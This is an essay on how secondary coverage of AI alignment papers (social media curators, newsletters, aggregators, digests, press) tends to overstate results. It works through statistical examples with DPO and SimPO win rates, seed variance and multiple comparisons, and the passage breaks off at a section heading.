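# How secondary coverage of alignment papers shapes what the field believes works

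## How alignment papers reach their readers

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend. They publish their results mostly as papers, and most of those appear first on arXiv, a free server where researchers post manuscripts before any journal or conference has reviewed them. Secondary coverage is anything written about a paper that people may read instead of it. It includes posts on X, newsletters, forum summaries, press reports, aggregators (sites that list or summarise papers in bulk, often by machine) and the digests that chatbots write on request.

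People who follow the field through secondary coverage hear about far more work than they could read, but they get it in shortened form, from writers who chose what to keep. The worry is that when shortening distorts the work, it usually makes methods look better established than the experiments justify.

### What it means for a method to "work"

When alignment researchers write that a training method works, they nearly always mean that a model trained with it scored higher than a baseline model on the same test. The baseline is either a model trained with an older method or the same model without the new training.

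The best-known methods belong to reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which trains a model towards outputs that people rate higher. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences, typically by showing people two answers and recording which one they prefer, and train a second network, the reward model, on those preferences to predict how people would rate an answer. Finally, they have the language model write answers, score them with the reward model, and adjust the language model towards higher scores. The classic version makes this adjustment with a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization, or PPO. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, skips the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning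 loop. It trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, making the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one.

In an invented example, a team trains two versions of one small open model, one with PPO (the baseline) and one with DPO (the new method). The team writes 200 test prompts and has a third model compare each version's answers with fixed reference answers. The judge model prefers the PPO version's answer to the reference on 100 prompts, a win rate of 50%, and the DPO version's on 110, a win rate of 55%. The team writes that DPO outperforms PPO.

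That sentence reports the test fairly, but its wording covers much more than the team tested. The team measured a gap of ten prompts, using one starting model, one set of preference data and one judge. They learned nothing about larger models, or about whether either version is more honest or harder to misuse. These limits are clear from the paper's methods section, but not from the sentence alone.

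### More papers than anyone can read

So many papers appear that few people could check their methods sections. Boboris (2026) reports in arXiv's announcement *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that the server received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Those totals cover all subjects, including physics and mathematics, so they are only a loose guide to alignment, but AI submissions have grown faster than the average. Avasthi (2026) reports that submissions to arXiv's artificial intelligence category rose more than sixfold over the last two years. Someone who carefully reads ten papers a week would get through about one in a thousand of the papers submitted in September 2026 during that month.

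On 1 October 2026 arXiv began to limit each submitter to two new papers a month. Boboris called this a stopgap while the staff improve their moderation tools and work out what to expect of authors who use AI. The limit applies only to the person who submits, not to every co-author, so the blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get round it by taking turns. arXiv still received a record 42,152 submissions in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

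Weissburg, Arora and colleagues (2024) begin *Position*, a study of paper-sharing on X, by observing that how researchers decide what to read has become "unclear", and later surveys have only partly answered the question. In *Scholar Inbox*, Flicke, Angrabeit and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,233 users of their paper-recommendation service, which is used mostly by people in machine learning and computer vision. Respondents also used search engines, preprint servers and social media, and few relied on other recommenders. Their answers can't be taken as typical, because they had already signed up for a tool that picks papers for them.

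In 2025 the publisher Springer Nature ran a much larger survey, of more than 10,000 academics across all the sciences. *Community and trust matter more than ever on social media* (Graham-Clare, 2026) reports that 78% use social platforms to discover research content and news. Its opening line attaches the same figure to a broader claim, that researchers "use social media for work", which is a small example of the drift this report is about. Use of X had fallen by ten percentage points in a year, and two-thirds of respondents agreed that untrustworthy content makes them rely less on social media for finding research.

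Neither survey, as reported, shows whether people who find a paper through a post go on to open the paper. If they do, finding it that way is harmless. The argument about secondary coverage holds only if people often read the post and not the paper.

### The kinds of coverage

The fastest secondary coverage comes from curators on X, who select papers for an audience, with or without comment. Weissburg and colleagues looked for accounts with large followings that regularly shared new preprints and did not mainly promote their own work, and found two, AK and Aran Komatsuzaki. Between December 2018 and October 2023, AK posted 9,171 different papers and Komatsuzaki 1,273. They posted half of the papers within 24 hours of the preprint appearing on arXiv and 95% within a week. Such accounts select papers but can hardly check them at that speed, since nobody outside the original team has had time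 to rerun anything. The two accounts are not independent filters, since AK had also posted 65% of the papers that Komatsuzaki chose.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, runs a more collective version called Daily Papers, where users submit recent preprints and vote for the ones they like. Voters may have a stake in the papers, since authors can claim their own work there, which Hugging Face recommends as a way of "helping build your personal brand". *Paper Espresso* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 13,388 papers that appeared on the page between May 2023 and April 2026. The page covers about 2 to 3% of arXiv, but its share of AI papers must be higher, because arXiv also includes other sciences. Even this selection is more than anyone could read, peaking at 923 papers in October 2025.

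Attention within the selection is uneven. The median paper received 13 upvotes, the paper at the 90th percentile 52, and the most popular one 664. Du and colleagues take this long tail as evidence that upvotes separate high-impact work from the rest, and they call the papers "community-validated". That is a stretch, because the distribution could look the same if votes had nothing to do with whether a result holds up. The skew shows that voters agree about what is interesting, or that they see what others have voted for. Du and colleagues also found that papers with unusual combinations of topics received about twice the median upvotes of conventional ones. This suggests that people vote partly for surprise, which a careful re-test of a known method rarely offers.

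Topics on Daily Papers also fade quickly. For each topic with at least 15 papers, Du and colleagues computed its monthly share of all topic labels. The median topic took eight months to reach its highest share and one month to fall to half of it. The one-month figure probably exaggerates the speed, because the share of a topic with a few dozen papers over three years varies a lot from month to month, and its highest month is usually followed by a much lower one. Larger shifts are easier to trust. In mid-2024, around a quarter of the reinforcement learning papers on the page mentioned RLHF. By early 2025, about 65% mentioned group relative policy optimization, a newer algorithm that scores several answers to the same prompt against one another, and mentions of RLHF had dropped away. A researcher who spends a year testing a popular alignment method may well publish after readers have turned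 to other methods.

Newsletters are slower and involve more judgment. The best-documented one in alignment is the Alignment Newsletter, which Rohin Shah started in 2018. In *Alignment Newsletter Three Year Retrospective* (2021), Shah sorts his summaries into two types. An "advertisement" states the problem and the results so that readers can decide whether to open the paper, while an "explanation" also conveys the key insights so that they don't need to open it. Over time he had moved towards explanations and become more selective. He wrote that he chose articles partly by how well they agreed with his own understanding of alignment, so he asked readers not to treat inclusion as a judgment on anyone's work.

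A good newsletter can make a paper look weaker than its own abstract does. In *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective* (2019), Shah argued for printing his opinions because people who write papers believe in their ideas and lean towards the positive, so a researcher who didn't do the work can put the results in proportion. This is an objection to any blanket claim that coverage inflates results, though it applies better to coverage by an expert with space to comment than to a list. In its highlights, *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* (2026) gives one alignment result a single line: adding synthetic documents about well-aligned AI during training "reduces misaligned behavior from 45% to 9%". The line leaves out which model was trained, which test was used, and who or what judged the behaviour.

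That issue also appeared on LessWrong, one of the forums where alignment researchers and interested outsiders post. A forum lets readers object in public, which an email doesn't, but only some readers will take the time to comment. Shah cross-posted every issue to two forums and to Twitter, and in 2019 he estimated that he received a comment on the content about once every three or four weeks.

Machine-written pages cover the most papers but give each one the least space. Hugging Face attaches a one-sentence AI summary to papers on its site. Some of these summaries report failures plainly, such as the one for UrbanGround, a navigation test on which models did badly over long tasks. Others read like product copy. The one for AgentScope, a toolkit for building AI agents, describes the software as supporting "efficient and safe development and deployment" but mentions no test of efficiency or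 safety. Du and colleagues built a system that gives each paper more space. It sends the title, the abstract and, where available, the full paper to a language model, which returns a summary of two to four sentences, a longer list of strengths and weaknesses, and some topic labels. The web page shows each paper as a card that readers have to expand to see the summary or the weaknesses.

The press has the broadest audience and covers the fewest individual papers. It tends to add a story to what it reports. Boboris presented the arXiv cap as a stopgap while staff adapt to authors who use AI, but Times Higher Education presented it as a measure against AI "slop". Newsletters for the general public are similar. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*, advertised as requiring no technical background, led its two November 2026 issues with criticism of Anthropic as it went public and with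 the US midterm elections.

### One claim on its way down the chain

The study of X curators is a convenient example of how a paper gets retold, because its numbers are simple and each retelling is easy to check. It covers machine learning in general, not alignment specifically. Weissburg and colleagues paired each paper the curators shared with an unshared one from the same venue and year, on a similar topic and by similarly prominent authors, and compared citations. Papers that AK posted had a median of 24 citations, compared with 14 for their matches, a ratio of about 1.7. Papers that Komatsuzaki posted had a median of 31, compared with 12 for their matches, a ratio of about 2.6.

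In the abstract this becomes "median citation counts 2-3 times higher". That fits Komatsuzaki, who accounts for 955 of the matched papers. It doesn't fit AK, who accounts for 6,890. The 95% intervals for AK's medians run from 23 to 25 and from 13 to 15, so even the most favourable pair of values gives a ratio below two. In their conference presentation, the nearest thing here to an author's thread on X, Weissburg and colleagues repeat the "2-3 times" and leave the two curators' medians out of the accompanying text. Another sentence changes more. The paper opens with how researchers find papers being unclear, while in the presentation researchers "increasingly rely on social media". An open question has turned into a finding, and the study never measured it. (Whether sharing causes the extra citations is a further question, and a harder one.)

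Digests are the next step between a paper and its readers. Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026) has an entry on a paper about sparse autoencoders, a tool for finding interpretable features inside a model. The entry opens by saying that steering a model by such features is "too fragile for safety-critical deployment". The next sentence makes the narrower claim that steering gave unreliable results when the context that activates a feature shifts. Readers who skim only the first sentence miss this condition. The digest also treats another paper's 125 upvotes as a "community signal" about which safety work is neglected, so it uses one layer of coverage as evidence in the next.

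Later papers shorten findings further, because a related-work section often has room for only a clause about each one. Weissburg and colleagues cover two randomised trials of tweeting in one clause, which says the trials suggest an insignificant correlation between tweets and citations. It leaves out the field and size of each trial. Nobody in these examples wrote anything outrageous, and most of the changes from one version to the next are small. Their effect depends on how many readers first encounter a finding in its latest version.

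### The argument, and its first premise

Put together, the case against secondary coverage has five premises:

1. Many readers rely on summaries of alignment papers and do not read the papers.
2. Many of the gains that those papers report are small, or hold only under particular conditions.
3. Summaries overstate them, which is to say that they make claims stronger, broader or more certain than the evidence supports.
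4. Coverage raises a paper's citations and the adoption of its method (its use in training recipes, software defaults and released models), whatever the paper's quality.
5. Independent checks come late and reach fewer people than the original claim did.

Therefore the field believes in its methods more firmly than the evidence allows.

The premises don't guarantee the conclusion, but they depend on one another enough that the argument would be weaker if any of them were false. For instance, if summaries were accurate, it would hardly matter how many people relied on them.

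Some direct evidence from alignment supports the first premise, nearly all of it from Shah's newsletter. In 2019 the newsletter had 889 subscribers. Shah estimated that the field had 100 to 200 technical and policy researchers, and he believed that nearly all of them read it. He often tried to write summaries detailed enough to replace the original. About 450 people opened a typical issue, and 10 to 15% of subscribers, or roughly 90 to 130 people, clicked on a link. By 2021 there were 2,443 subscribers and opens had doubled to about 950, but the click-through rate had fallen to 4%, so the number of people who clicked was still about 100.

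Shah offers several explanations, including that longer summaries gave people less need to click and that he was covering fewer items. The figures also miss subscribers who had already read the papers or looked them up later, and they count emails that were opened but not read. Still, about nine in ten of the people who opened an issue followed no link in it, and Shah had written it so that they wouldn't need to. For this audience at that time, reading summaries instead of papers seems to have been normal.

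The best reply is that the newsletter's subscribers may be the wrong audience. Shah looked up 25 of them at random and found nine with a visible interest in existential risk. Four were from the community that works on it, two were AI researchers sympathetic to the concern, and he described three as interested in AI and existential risk. Six more were researchers with no visible interest in existential risk, and the rest included students, people at startups and several whom he couldn't identify. An engineer who has to choose between PPO and DPO for next month's training run can read both papers and try both methods, and will learn more from trying them than from any newsletter. If such engineers make the decisions that count, then premise 1 describes people who don't make them.

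That reply probably works for the one or two methods an engineer is choosing between. It works less well for everything else the engineer has an opinion about, including most safety results outside their specialty, which is the gap Shah started the newsletter to fill. A better test would give alignment researchers a list of well-known papers and ask which they had read, which they had skimmed and which they knew only from what others wrote. Until someone does that, premise 1 is well supported for people who follow the field, plausible for researchers outside their specialties, and a guess for the people who choose the training methods.

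## Small margins and what they can show

Premise 2 is that many of the gains in alignment papers are small or hold only under particular conditions. In the invented example above, DPO beat PPO by ten prompts out of 200. Whether that margin is large depends on how much it would change if the team repeated the comparison with new prompts and newly trained models.

### What makes a margin small

A small-margin result is a reported improvement that is not clearly larger than the uncertainty of the comparison. Researchers usually measure that uncertainty with the standard error, which is roughly how far a measured gap typically falls from the average gap over endless repetitions. About 95% of repetitions land within 1.96 standard errors of that average, so a reported gap smaller than 1.96 standard errors counts as a small-margin result because two equally good methods could plausibly produce it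 by chance.

On this definition, the number of points alone does not determine whether a result is a small-margin one. A one-point gain with a margin of error of 0.4 points is small but well measured, so readers can believe it and only have to decide whether it matters to them. An eight-point gain on a 100-question test is a small-margin result because the margin of error is nearly 14 points.

Large gains can mislead as well. A method may gain ten points on one type of problem and nothing on any other, and adding more questions of the same type will never reveal this. The gain may also come from comparing the method with a poorly tuned baseline. Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, trained the same models with DPO many times, changing only the learning rate and β, a setting that controls how closely the model stays to its starting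 point. At 4 billion parameters, the best and worst combinations were about 295 Elo points apart, so the best model would win roughly 84.5% of head-to-head comparisons with the worst. The entire benefit of DPO over the starting model was 176 points, and the worst combinations left the model below where it began. A researcher who compared a new method with one of those bad DPO models would measure a large, precise gap and learn almost nothing about the new method.

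### SimPO's lead over DPO

SimPO is a DPO variant that became popular in 2024, and its paper includes enough numbers for readers to redo the calculations. DPO scores an answer by how much more probable it is under the model being trained than under a frozen reference copy. SimPO drops the reference copy and scores an answer by its average log-probability per token. It trains the model until the preferred answer's score exceeds the rejected one's by a set margin.

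In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) compared SimPO with DPO on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 prompts. For each prompt, GPT-4 Turbo gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better than a reference answer, which GPT-4 Turbo also wrote. The win rate is the average of those probabilities. Starting from the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3-Instruct, SimPO training gave a length-corrected win rate of 44.7%, and DPO training gave 40.3%.

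If a model simply wins or loses each prompt, a win rate *p* on *n* prompts has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$$

With *n* = 805, the standard error is 1.75 points for SimPO and 1.73 for DPO. If the two samples are independent, the standard error of the gap is the square root of the sum of their squares, or 2.46 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of 4.8 points. The measured gap of 4.4 points is just inside that margin, so on this calculation SimPO's lead is a small-margin result.

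The calculation is too pessimistic, though. The judge gives probabilities, which vary less than wins and losses do, and Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, points out that the formula tends to give too wide a margin for fractional scores. The two samples aren't independent either, since both models answered the same 805 prompts. Some prompts are hard for both, and comparing the models prompt by prompt removes that shared difficulty. If *r* is the correlation between their scores across prompts, the standard error of the gap becomes

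$$\sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2r\,SE_A\,SE_B}$$

Meng and colleagues report a standard error of 1.4 points for each model, most likely for the raw win rate, without the length correction. They don't report the correlation between the models' scores. If it were near 0.5, the value Miller uses as an illustration, the margin of error on the difference between two models would be almost a third smaller than if the scores were uncorrelated.

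The length correction matters more. Judges like long answers, so Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fitted a regression that predicts the judge's preference from the model's identity, the difference in length and the difficulty of the prompt. They then set the length difference to zero and averaged the predictions. Predictions from a fitted curve vary less from prompt to prompt than the judge's own verdicts, which is probably why length-controlled scores come with smaller standard errors. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, report about 0.8 points for length-controlled win rates on their own 8-billion-parameter models and 1.2 to 1.3 for raw ones. Applied to SimPO, these figures give quite different answers:

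| Win rate and method | Gap (points) | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Length-controlled, win-or-lose formula, independent samples | 4.4 | 4.8 |
| Raw, standard errors of 1.4, independent samples | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| Raw, standard errors of 1.4, paired with *r* = 0.5 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| Length-controlled, standard errors of 0.8, independent samples | 4.4 | 2.2 |

The raw lead is a small-margin result even with pairing, but the length-controlled lead probably isn't, at least as far as the choice of prompts is concerned. It is a little odd that the length correction widens the gap at all, since the two models' answers differ in average length by only about 3%.

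A small standard error also doesn't show that the length correction is accurate. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) compared win rates with human judgments for GPT-4 answers in several styles. People preferred the concise answers to the reference 10.8% of the time, but the length-controlled win rate was 35.2%. For two other styles, the length-controlled rate was too low by 7 and 17 points. The raw win rate stayed within about 5 points of the human figure in all three cases. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that if a model's answers are always longer than the reference, there are no answers of equal length from which to estimate the correction. Dubois and colleagues have good evidence that their correction helps on average, since it raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between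 anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98. But that comparison covered only 38 models and had a p-value of 0.07, so the improvement is also a small margin that misses the usual 0.05 threshold.

Meng and colleagues' best evidence is that SimPO had a higher win rate than DPO with all four starting models they tested. In three of the comparisons the raw lead was 8.3, 9.9 and 4.8 points, which is well outside the margin even without pairing, so luck with the prompts can't explain it. The evidence is weakest for Llama-3-Instruct, the comparison in which the models were strongest. There the raw lead was only 2.6 points, and on Arena-Hard, a second test of 500 technical prompts, SimPO scored 33.8% and DPO 32.6%, with intervals about four points wide.

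In an appendix, Meng and colleagues report relabelling the Llama-3-Instruct training data with a stronger reward model and training everything again. DPO's length-controlled win rate rose from 40.3% to 48.2%, so better data improved on DPO's original result more than switching to SimPO had. SimPO rose to 53.7% and kept its lead on that measure, but the two methods' raw win rates tied at 47.5%. Meng and colleagues concluded that a strong starting model and good data make the differences between algorithms "less pronounced".

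Many tests are much smaller than AlpacaEval. Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid (2024), in *PORT*, used DPO to improve mathematical reasoning and tested it partly on AQuA, a set of 254 multiple-choice algebra questions. The score rose from 31.5% for the base model to 35.0%. That is nine more correct answers, with an unpaired margin of about 8 points, or some 21 answers. They give the gain as a relative increase of 14.41%, which sounds a good deal more solid than nine answers. (From the base model it works out at 11%. Something close to 14% comes from using the intermediate fine-tuned model, which had scored slightly lower.)

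### Training the same model twice

All of these standard errors estimate how much the same trained models' scores would vary with different prompts. They don't account for variation between training runs. A team that trained the same model again would get a somewhat different model, because training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples and some starting values. A number called the seed determines these choices, and seed variance is the spread in results when only the seed changes.

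In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) describe teaching language models to reason in Greek. They compared training data and schedules by the accuracy of the resulting models for several weeks before they trained one configuration three times with different seeds. On a fixed test of 1,000 items, those three models scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. The range of 7.7 points was larger than every difference they had been trying to explain. They calculated that detecting a real difference of 3.2 points would take about 40 training runs for each recipe.

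This result comes from general machine learning, not alignment, and three runs give only a rough idea of the spread, since a single bad run accounts for nearly all of it. In safety research, *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) measured how harmful a model's answers become after ordinary fine-tuning, using five seeds for each configuration. In the most extreme case, a one-billion-parameter Llama model had a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed. Harmfulness rose in every case, so the direction of the effect did not depend on the seed, but an estimate of its size from a single run could have been well off.

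SimPO's length-controlled lead with Llama-3-Instruct is 4.4 points, with a 95% margin of error of about 2 points, but the published standard errors don't cover variation from retraining. If retraining moved each of the two win rates by a standard deviation of two points, which is a guess, the margin of error would grow to about 6 points and exceed the lead, making it a small-margin result again.

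Published error bars are often too narrow, even as estimates of the uncertainty from prompts alone. Miller found that treating questions about the same passage as independent can make a test's standard error three times too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that typical language model evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

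### Picking the winner

The 1.96 rule allows a false alarm in one comparison out of twenty. A researcher who compares 19 useless methods with a baseline, each on independent data, has a 62% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With 19 comparisons, a result needs a p-value below 0.0026. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, applies less strict corrections to every pair of models.

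No correction within a paper can account for selection between papers. Suppose 19 teams each invent a DPO variant and run one comparison, and only the teams with a significant gain publish. Each published paper would look sound on its own, and readers could not count the failures.

Selection also exaggerates real gains. Suppose a method truly adds one point, and the comparison has a standard error of two points. The measured gain is significant only if it exceeds 3.9 points, which happens about one time in fourteen. So anyone who reads about the method only when the result is significant will overestimate its gain by a factor of about four or more.

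Tuning is another point at which researchers select the best result. Meng and colleagues searched two values of β, six target margins and four learning rates for SimPO, up to 48 combinations, and three values of β and four learning rates for DPO, up to 12. A larger search is natural because SimPO has an extra setting to tune, but the best of 48 tries benefits more from luck than the best of 12 if the same test picks the winner and supplies the final score. They did tune every baseline, and they warned that earlier papers might have reported "suboptimal baseline results" because researchers underrated tuning. They also found that many DPO variants had no advantage over standard DPO, a finding that two later studies examined directly.

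### Nineteen rivals to DPO

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared DPO and its variants using the same training code, data, optimizer and learning rate, changing only the loss function. All the models came from the Qwen 2.5 family. The main test was GSM8K, a set of 1,319 grade-school maths problems, and the preference data came from the models' own answers to GSM8K's training problems. In the largest experiment, Li trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with DPO and 19 other methods, five times each, for 100 runs in all.

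DPO averaged 49.8%. Eleven alternatives scored higher and eight scored lower, but after a Bonferroni correction none was significantly better. Only SimPO differed significantly from DPO, scoring 38.2%, or 11.5 points lower. Li concluded that practitioners "can safely use vanilla DPO" and estimated the effect of the loss function at about one point, compared with about 50 for model size.

Some variants may be better than DPO even though the study found no winner. The top one, ORPO, beat DPO by 4.1 points (p = 0.013), which would count as significant in a paper about ORPO alone and missed only the corrected threshold of 0.0026. The ordinary 95% interval for ORPO's gain runs from about 1 to 7 points. Another variant, DPOP, gained 3.9 points (p = 0.019). With five runs per method and a standard deviation of about two points between runs, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a gain of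 around 4 points at the ordinary threshold, or between 6 and 7 at the corrected one. Li states that the design had 80% power for effects of one point, which can't be right with that much variation. The study could rule out very large gains, but it would have missed most of the gains claimed for DPO variants.

The estimate of one point also looks too low. It fits Li's first results, in which DPO and two variants, IPO and KTO, scored within 1.2 points of one another at this size. Li then found that a bug had kept the training data in the same order for every seed, so supposedly separate runs were identical. After the fix, the scores spanned 3.2 points, with IPO highest and DPO lowest. In the 100-run experiment, IPO beat DPO by 2.6 points. Neither result is conclusive, but they agree, and they suggest that the choice between these loss functions may be worth two or three points on this test.

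The bug also raises a doubt about the 100 runs. Li reports that for 12 of the 20 methods, all five seeds ended training with exactly the same loss, which normally means the five models were identical. Yet the results table shows different accuracies across seeds for every method. Li does not explain this discrepancy, so it is unclear what the spread measures for those 12 methods.

SimPO's 11.5-point collapse may largely be due to badly chosen hyperparameters, the same problem as a badly tuned baseline except that it makes the new method look worse instead of better. Li says that each variant ran with its "published default hyperparameters", but SimPO ran with a β of 0.1 and a target margin of 0.5, while Meng and colleagues advise a β between 2.0 and 2.5. The ratio of margin to β determines how far apart training is meant to push the two answers. Li's ratio of 5 is at least six times any ratio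 that Meng and colleagues used in their four main settings, and they had found that too large a margin makes the model worse.

With the same setting at 7 billion parameters, SimPO came first with 85.8%, followed by DPO with 83.9%. Simple training on correct answers, which had beaten all the preference methods in the core comparison at 1.5 billion, scored only 76.4%. Li presents this as a complete reversal of the ranking. SimPO improved enormously relative to the others, but its lead over DPO is 2.0 points on 1,319 problems, inside an unpaired margin of 2.7. That lead also depends on the grader requiring answers in a fixed format. When the grader accepts other formats, DPO leads with 85.0% and SimPO drops to fourth of the five methods with 81.0%. Li acknowledges that formatting drives the reversal. The safest conclusion is that a ranking at one model size is a poor guide to the ranking at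 another.

The results on other tests may be the most useful. At 1.5 billion parameters, the best and worst of five methods were 19.3 points apart on GSM8K. The same models were 0.5 points apart on MATH, a set of 5,000 harder problems, and 0.5 points apart on average across three tests of general reasoning. The best method on GSM8K, a form of reinforcement learning, beat DPO there by 8.9 points, with three runs of each and little variation between them, but led it by less than 0.1 points on MATH. Its gain was large and well measured, but confined to the kind of problem used in training. This doesn't prove that the methods would be equal elsewhere, because every model scored within 0.3 points of the untrained one on the general tests, which left hardly any training effect to compare.

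### What remains after equal tuning

Li kept the settings fixed, whereas Gorbatovski and colleagues searched for the best settings for each method, which is fairer to methods that need unusual ones. They compared DPO with seven other methods, including SimPO, IPO and ORPO. All started from the same instruction-trained model, and for each method they tried at least six values of β and four learning rates. ORPO normally combines instruction training and preference training in one stage and has no β of this kind, so they split it into two stages and added a β.

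Tuning mattered about as much as the differences papers usually report between methods. At 8 billion parameters, adjusting β alone raised ORPO's length-controlled win rate by 3.5 points and that of a similar method, ASFT, by 8.3. When a smaller model summarised Reddit posts, seven of the eight methods scored between 90.2% and 92.6%. With 500 test examples, the margin of error on the difference between two methods is about 3.5 points, so the test can't rank these seven. Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that previously reported advantages "often disappear" after tuning.

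Pairwise and pointwise methods still differed. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO are pairwise methods, which train on the gap between the preferred answer's score and the rejected answer's score. The other four are pointwise methods, which raise the preferred answer's score and lower the rejected answer's score separately, however far apart the two already are. On Arena-Hard, the 8-billion-parameter models trained with pairwise methods scored between 19.0% and 21.5%, and those trained with pointwise methods scored between 13.5% and 17.3%. The two groups' scores did not overlap on the other measures either.

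To test whether this could be chance, Gorbatovski and colleagues considered all 70 ways of dividing eight methods into two groups of four. Only one division puts the four best together in the predicted group, which gives a p-value of 1/70, or 0.014, the lowest this test can produce. That p-value overstates the evidence if they chose the grouping after noticing the pattern. But the same separation appeared when they repeated the experiment with Mistral 7B, a model from a different family, which is better evidence than the p-value. The results were mixed with a 3-billion-parameter model. Their explanation, a hypothesis with some experimental support, is that pointwise methods waste some of a model's capacity on pairs it already ranks correctly, which matters only when the task is neither very easy nor very hard for the model.

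The loss function can matter. When Gorbatovski and colleagues grouped methods by how they work, they found a choice that changed scores by several points. Comparisons between individual methods mostly gave overlapping intervals. For instance, SimPO scored 2.5 points more than DPO on Arena-Hard, but each score had a margin of error of nearly two points.

### How far the premise holds

Premise 2 is well supported for claims that a new variant beats DPO. The leads are often a few points, settings and data can move the scores by as much, and rankings change with the model and the test. This evidence comes from alignment methods themselves, but from a narrow part of the field. Li tested mostly maths, and Gorbatovski and colleagues tested mostly chat quality as judged by a model. Neither covers honesty, the detection of deception, interpretability or the oversight of AI agents, so extending the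 premise to those areas is a guess.

The margins are much larger for the broader claim that preference training has an effect. On the Reddit task, the starting model had a win rate of 35.6% and nearly every trained version exceeded 90%. No plausible correction for seeds or multiple comparisons would remove a gap that large. Readers can rely on the claim that DPO improves chat quality over instruction training alone, but usually not on the claim that the latest variant improves on DPO.

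Small gains are valuable when they are measured well, since ten real gains of one point each could add up to a much better model, if they combine. People who develop these methods could argue that progress consists of small gains, and that a field that ignored everything below five points would lose most of its progress. But nobody knows which small-margin results are real, so even a long list of them may add up to nothing. Finding out takes larger tests than most papers use. On Miller's illustrative assumptions, a test needs about 1,000 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference, and several times as many if each model gives only one randomly sampled answer per question.

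An engineer doesn't always need that certainty. If two methods take the same resources and switching back is easy, an engineer can reasonably use the one that is probably better. SimPO may be worth using even if it only ties with DPO, because it cut training time by about 20% in Meng and colleagues' tests. But the engineer also has to weigh the gain against losses on other tests, which can be much larger. When Meng and colleagues trained Llama-3-Instruct with SimPO at a moderate learning rate, it had a length-controlled win rate of 44.6% and solved 77.0% of grade-school maths problems, close to the original model's 78.5%. The version they released was trained at a higher learning rate. Its win rate was 53.7%, but its maths score fell to 57.4%.

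## How a summary comes to say more than the paper

In Meng and colleagues' tables, SimPO's lead over DPO changes with the model, the test and the measure, but a one-line summary of SimPO leaves this out. Premise 3 is that such summaries overstate results, meaning they make claims stronger, broader or more certain than the paper's evidence supports. *RIGOURATE* (2026), a project that trains language models to find overstated claims in machine learning papers, defines overstatement in nearly the same way and gives "limited evidence or unjustified generalisation" as typical causes.

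Under this definition, a summary overstates a paper when it claims more than the paper's evidence supports, whether or not the claim is true. A newsletter can therefore overstate a paper whose method later turns out to work very well, or accurately report a result that is wrong.

### What doesn't count

Every summary leaves things out, and most omissions are harmless. One way to tell fair simplification from overstatement is to ask whether restoring the missing detail would change what most readers conclude. If a newsletter leaves out the learning rate, restoring it would not change their conclusions. But if the newsletter reports an 80% cut in deceptive answers without mentioning that the model gave five such answers in 1,000 before training and one afterwards, it overstates the result, because most readers would conclude something different if they knew those numbers.

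Selecting papers for their favourable results also misleads readers, even when every summary is accurate. If an editor summarises ten successes and ignores ten failed re-tests, checking the summaries against the ten papers won't reveal the bias. To find it, a reader has to look at what the editor left out.

A summary that faithfully repeats an overstated abstract is harder to classify. Its readers still come away with an exaggerated belief, but the overstatement came from the abstract, so more careful newsletters would do little to prevent it.

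### Five changes of wording

*Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings* (2024) sorts the differences between findings and reports of them into causality, certainty, generality and sensationalism. A writer may present a correlation as a cause, drop a hedge, extend a finding about older people with type 2 diabetes to everyone with diabetes, or make the tone more exciting. Alignment researchers mostly compare models they trained themselves, so they have less trouble with correlation and causation than diet researchers do. The size of a gain matters more in their work, but the paper has no separate category for it.

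There are five main ways a summary can change a claim that one method beats another. The numbers below come from SimPO's paper, except the margin of error, which is the unpaired one calculated earlier. The example wording is invented.

| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| "Up to" disappears | SimPO beat DPO by up to 6.4 points | SimPO beat DPO by 6.4 points |
| The best case becomes the typical case | The best SimPO model, trained from Gemma 2, had a win rate of 72.4% | SimPO models have a win rate of 72.4% |
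| A past result becomes a general truth | The SimPO models scored higher than the DPO models | SimPO is better than DPO |
| The setting disappears | SimPO improved the chat answers of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters | SimPO improves language models |
| The uncertainty disappears | SimPO led by 2.6 points, with a margin of error of about 4 | SimPO led by 2.6 points |

The best-case example, a Gemma model, is less impressive than it looks because the model already had a length-controlled win rate of 51.1% before Meng and colleagues trained it with SimPO. In their four main comparisons, the SimPO models had win rates between 21.5% and 44.7%.

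The change of tense is the hardest to judge. Machine learning researchers write in the present tense by convention, so they may take "SimPO outperforms DPO" to mean only that SimPO scored higher in the tests, but a reader from outside the field has no reason to know this convention.

### From "up to 6.4" to "+6.4"

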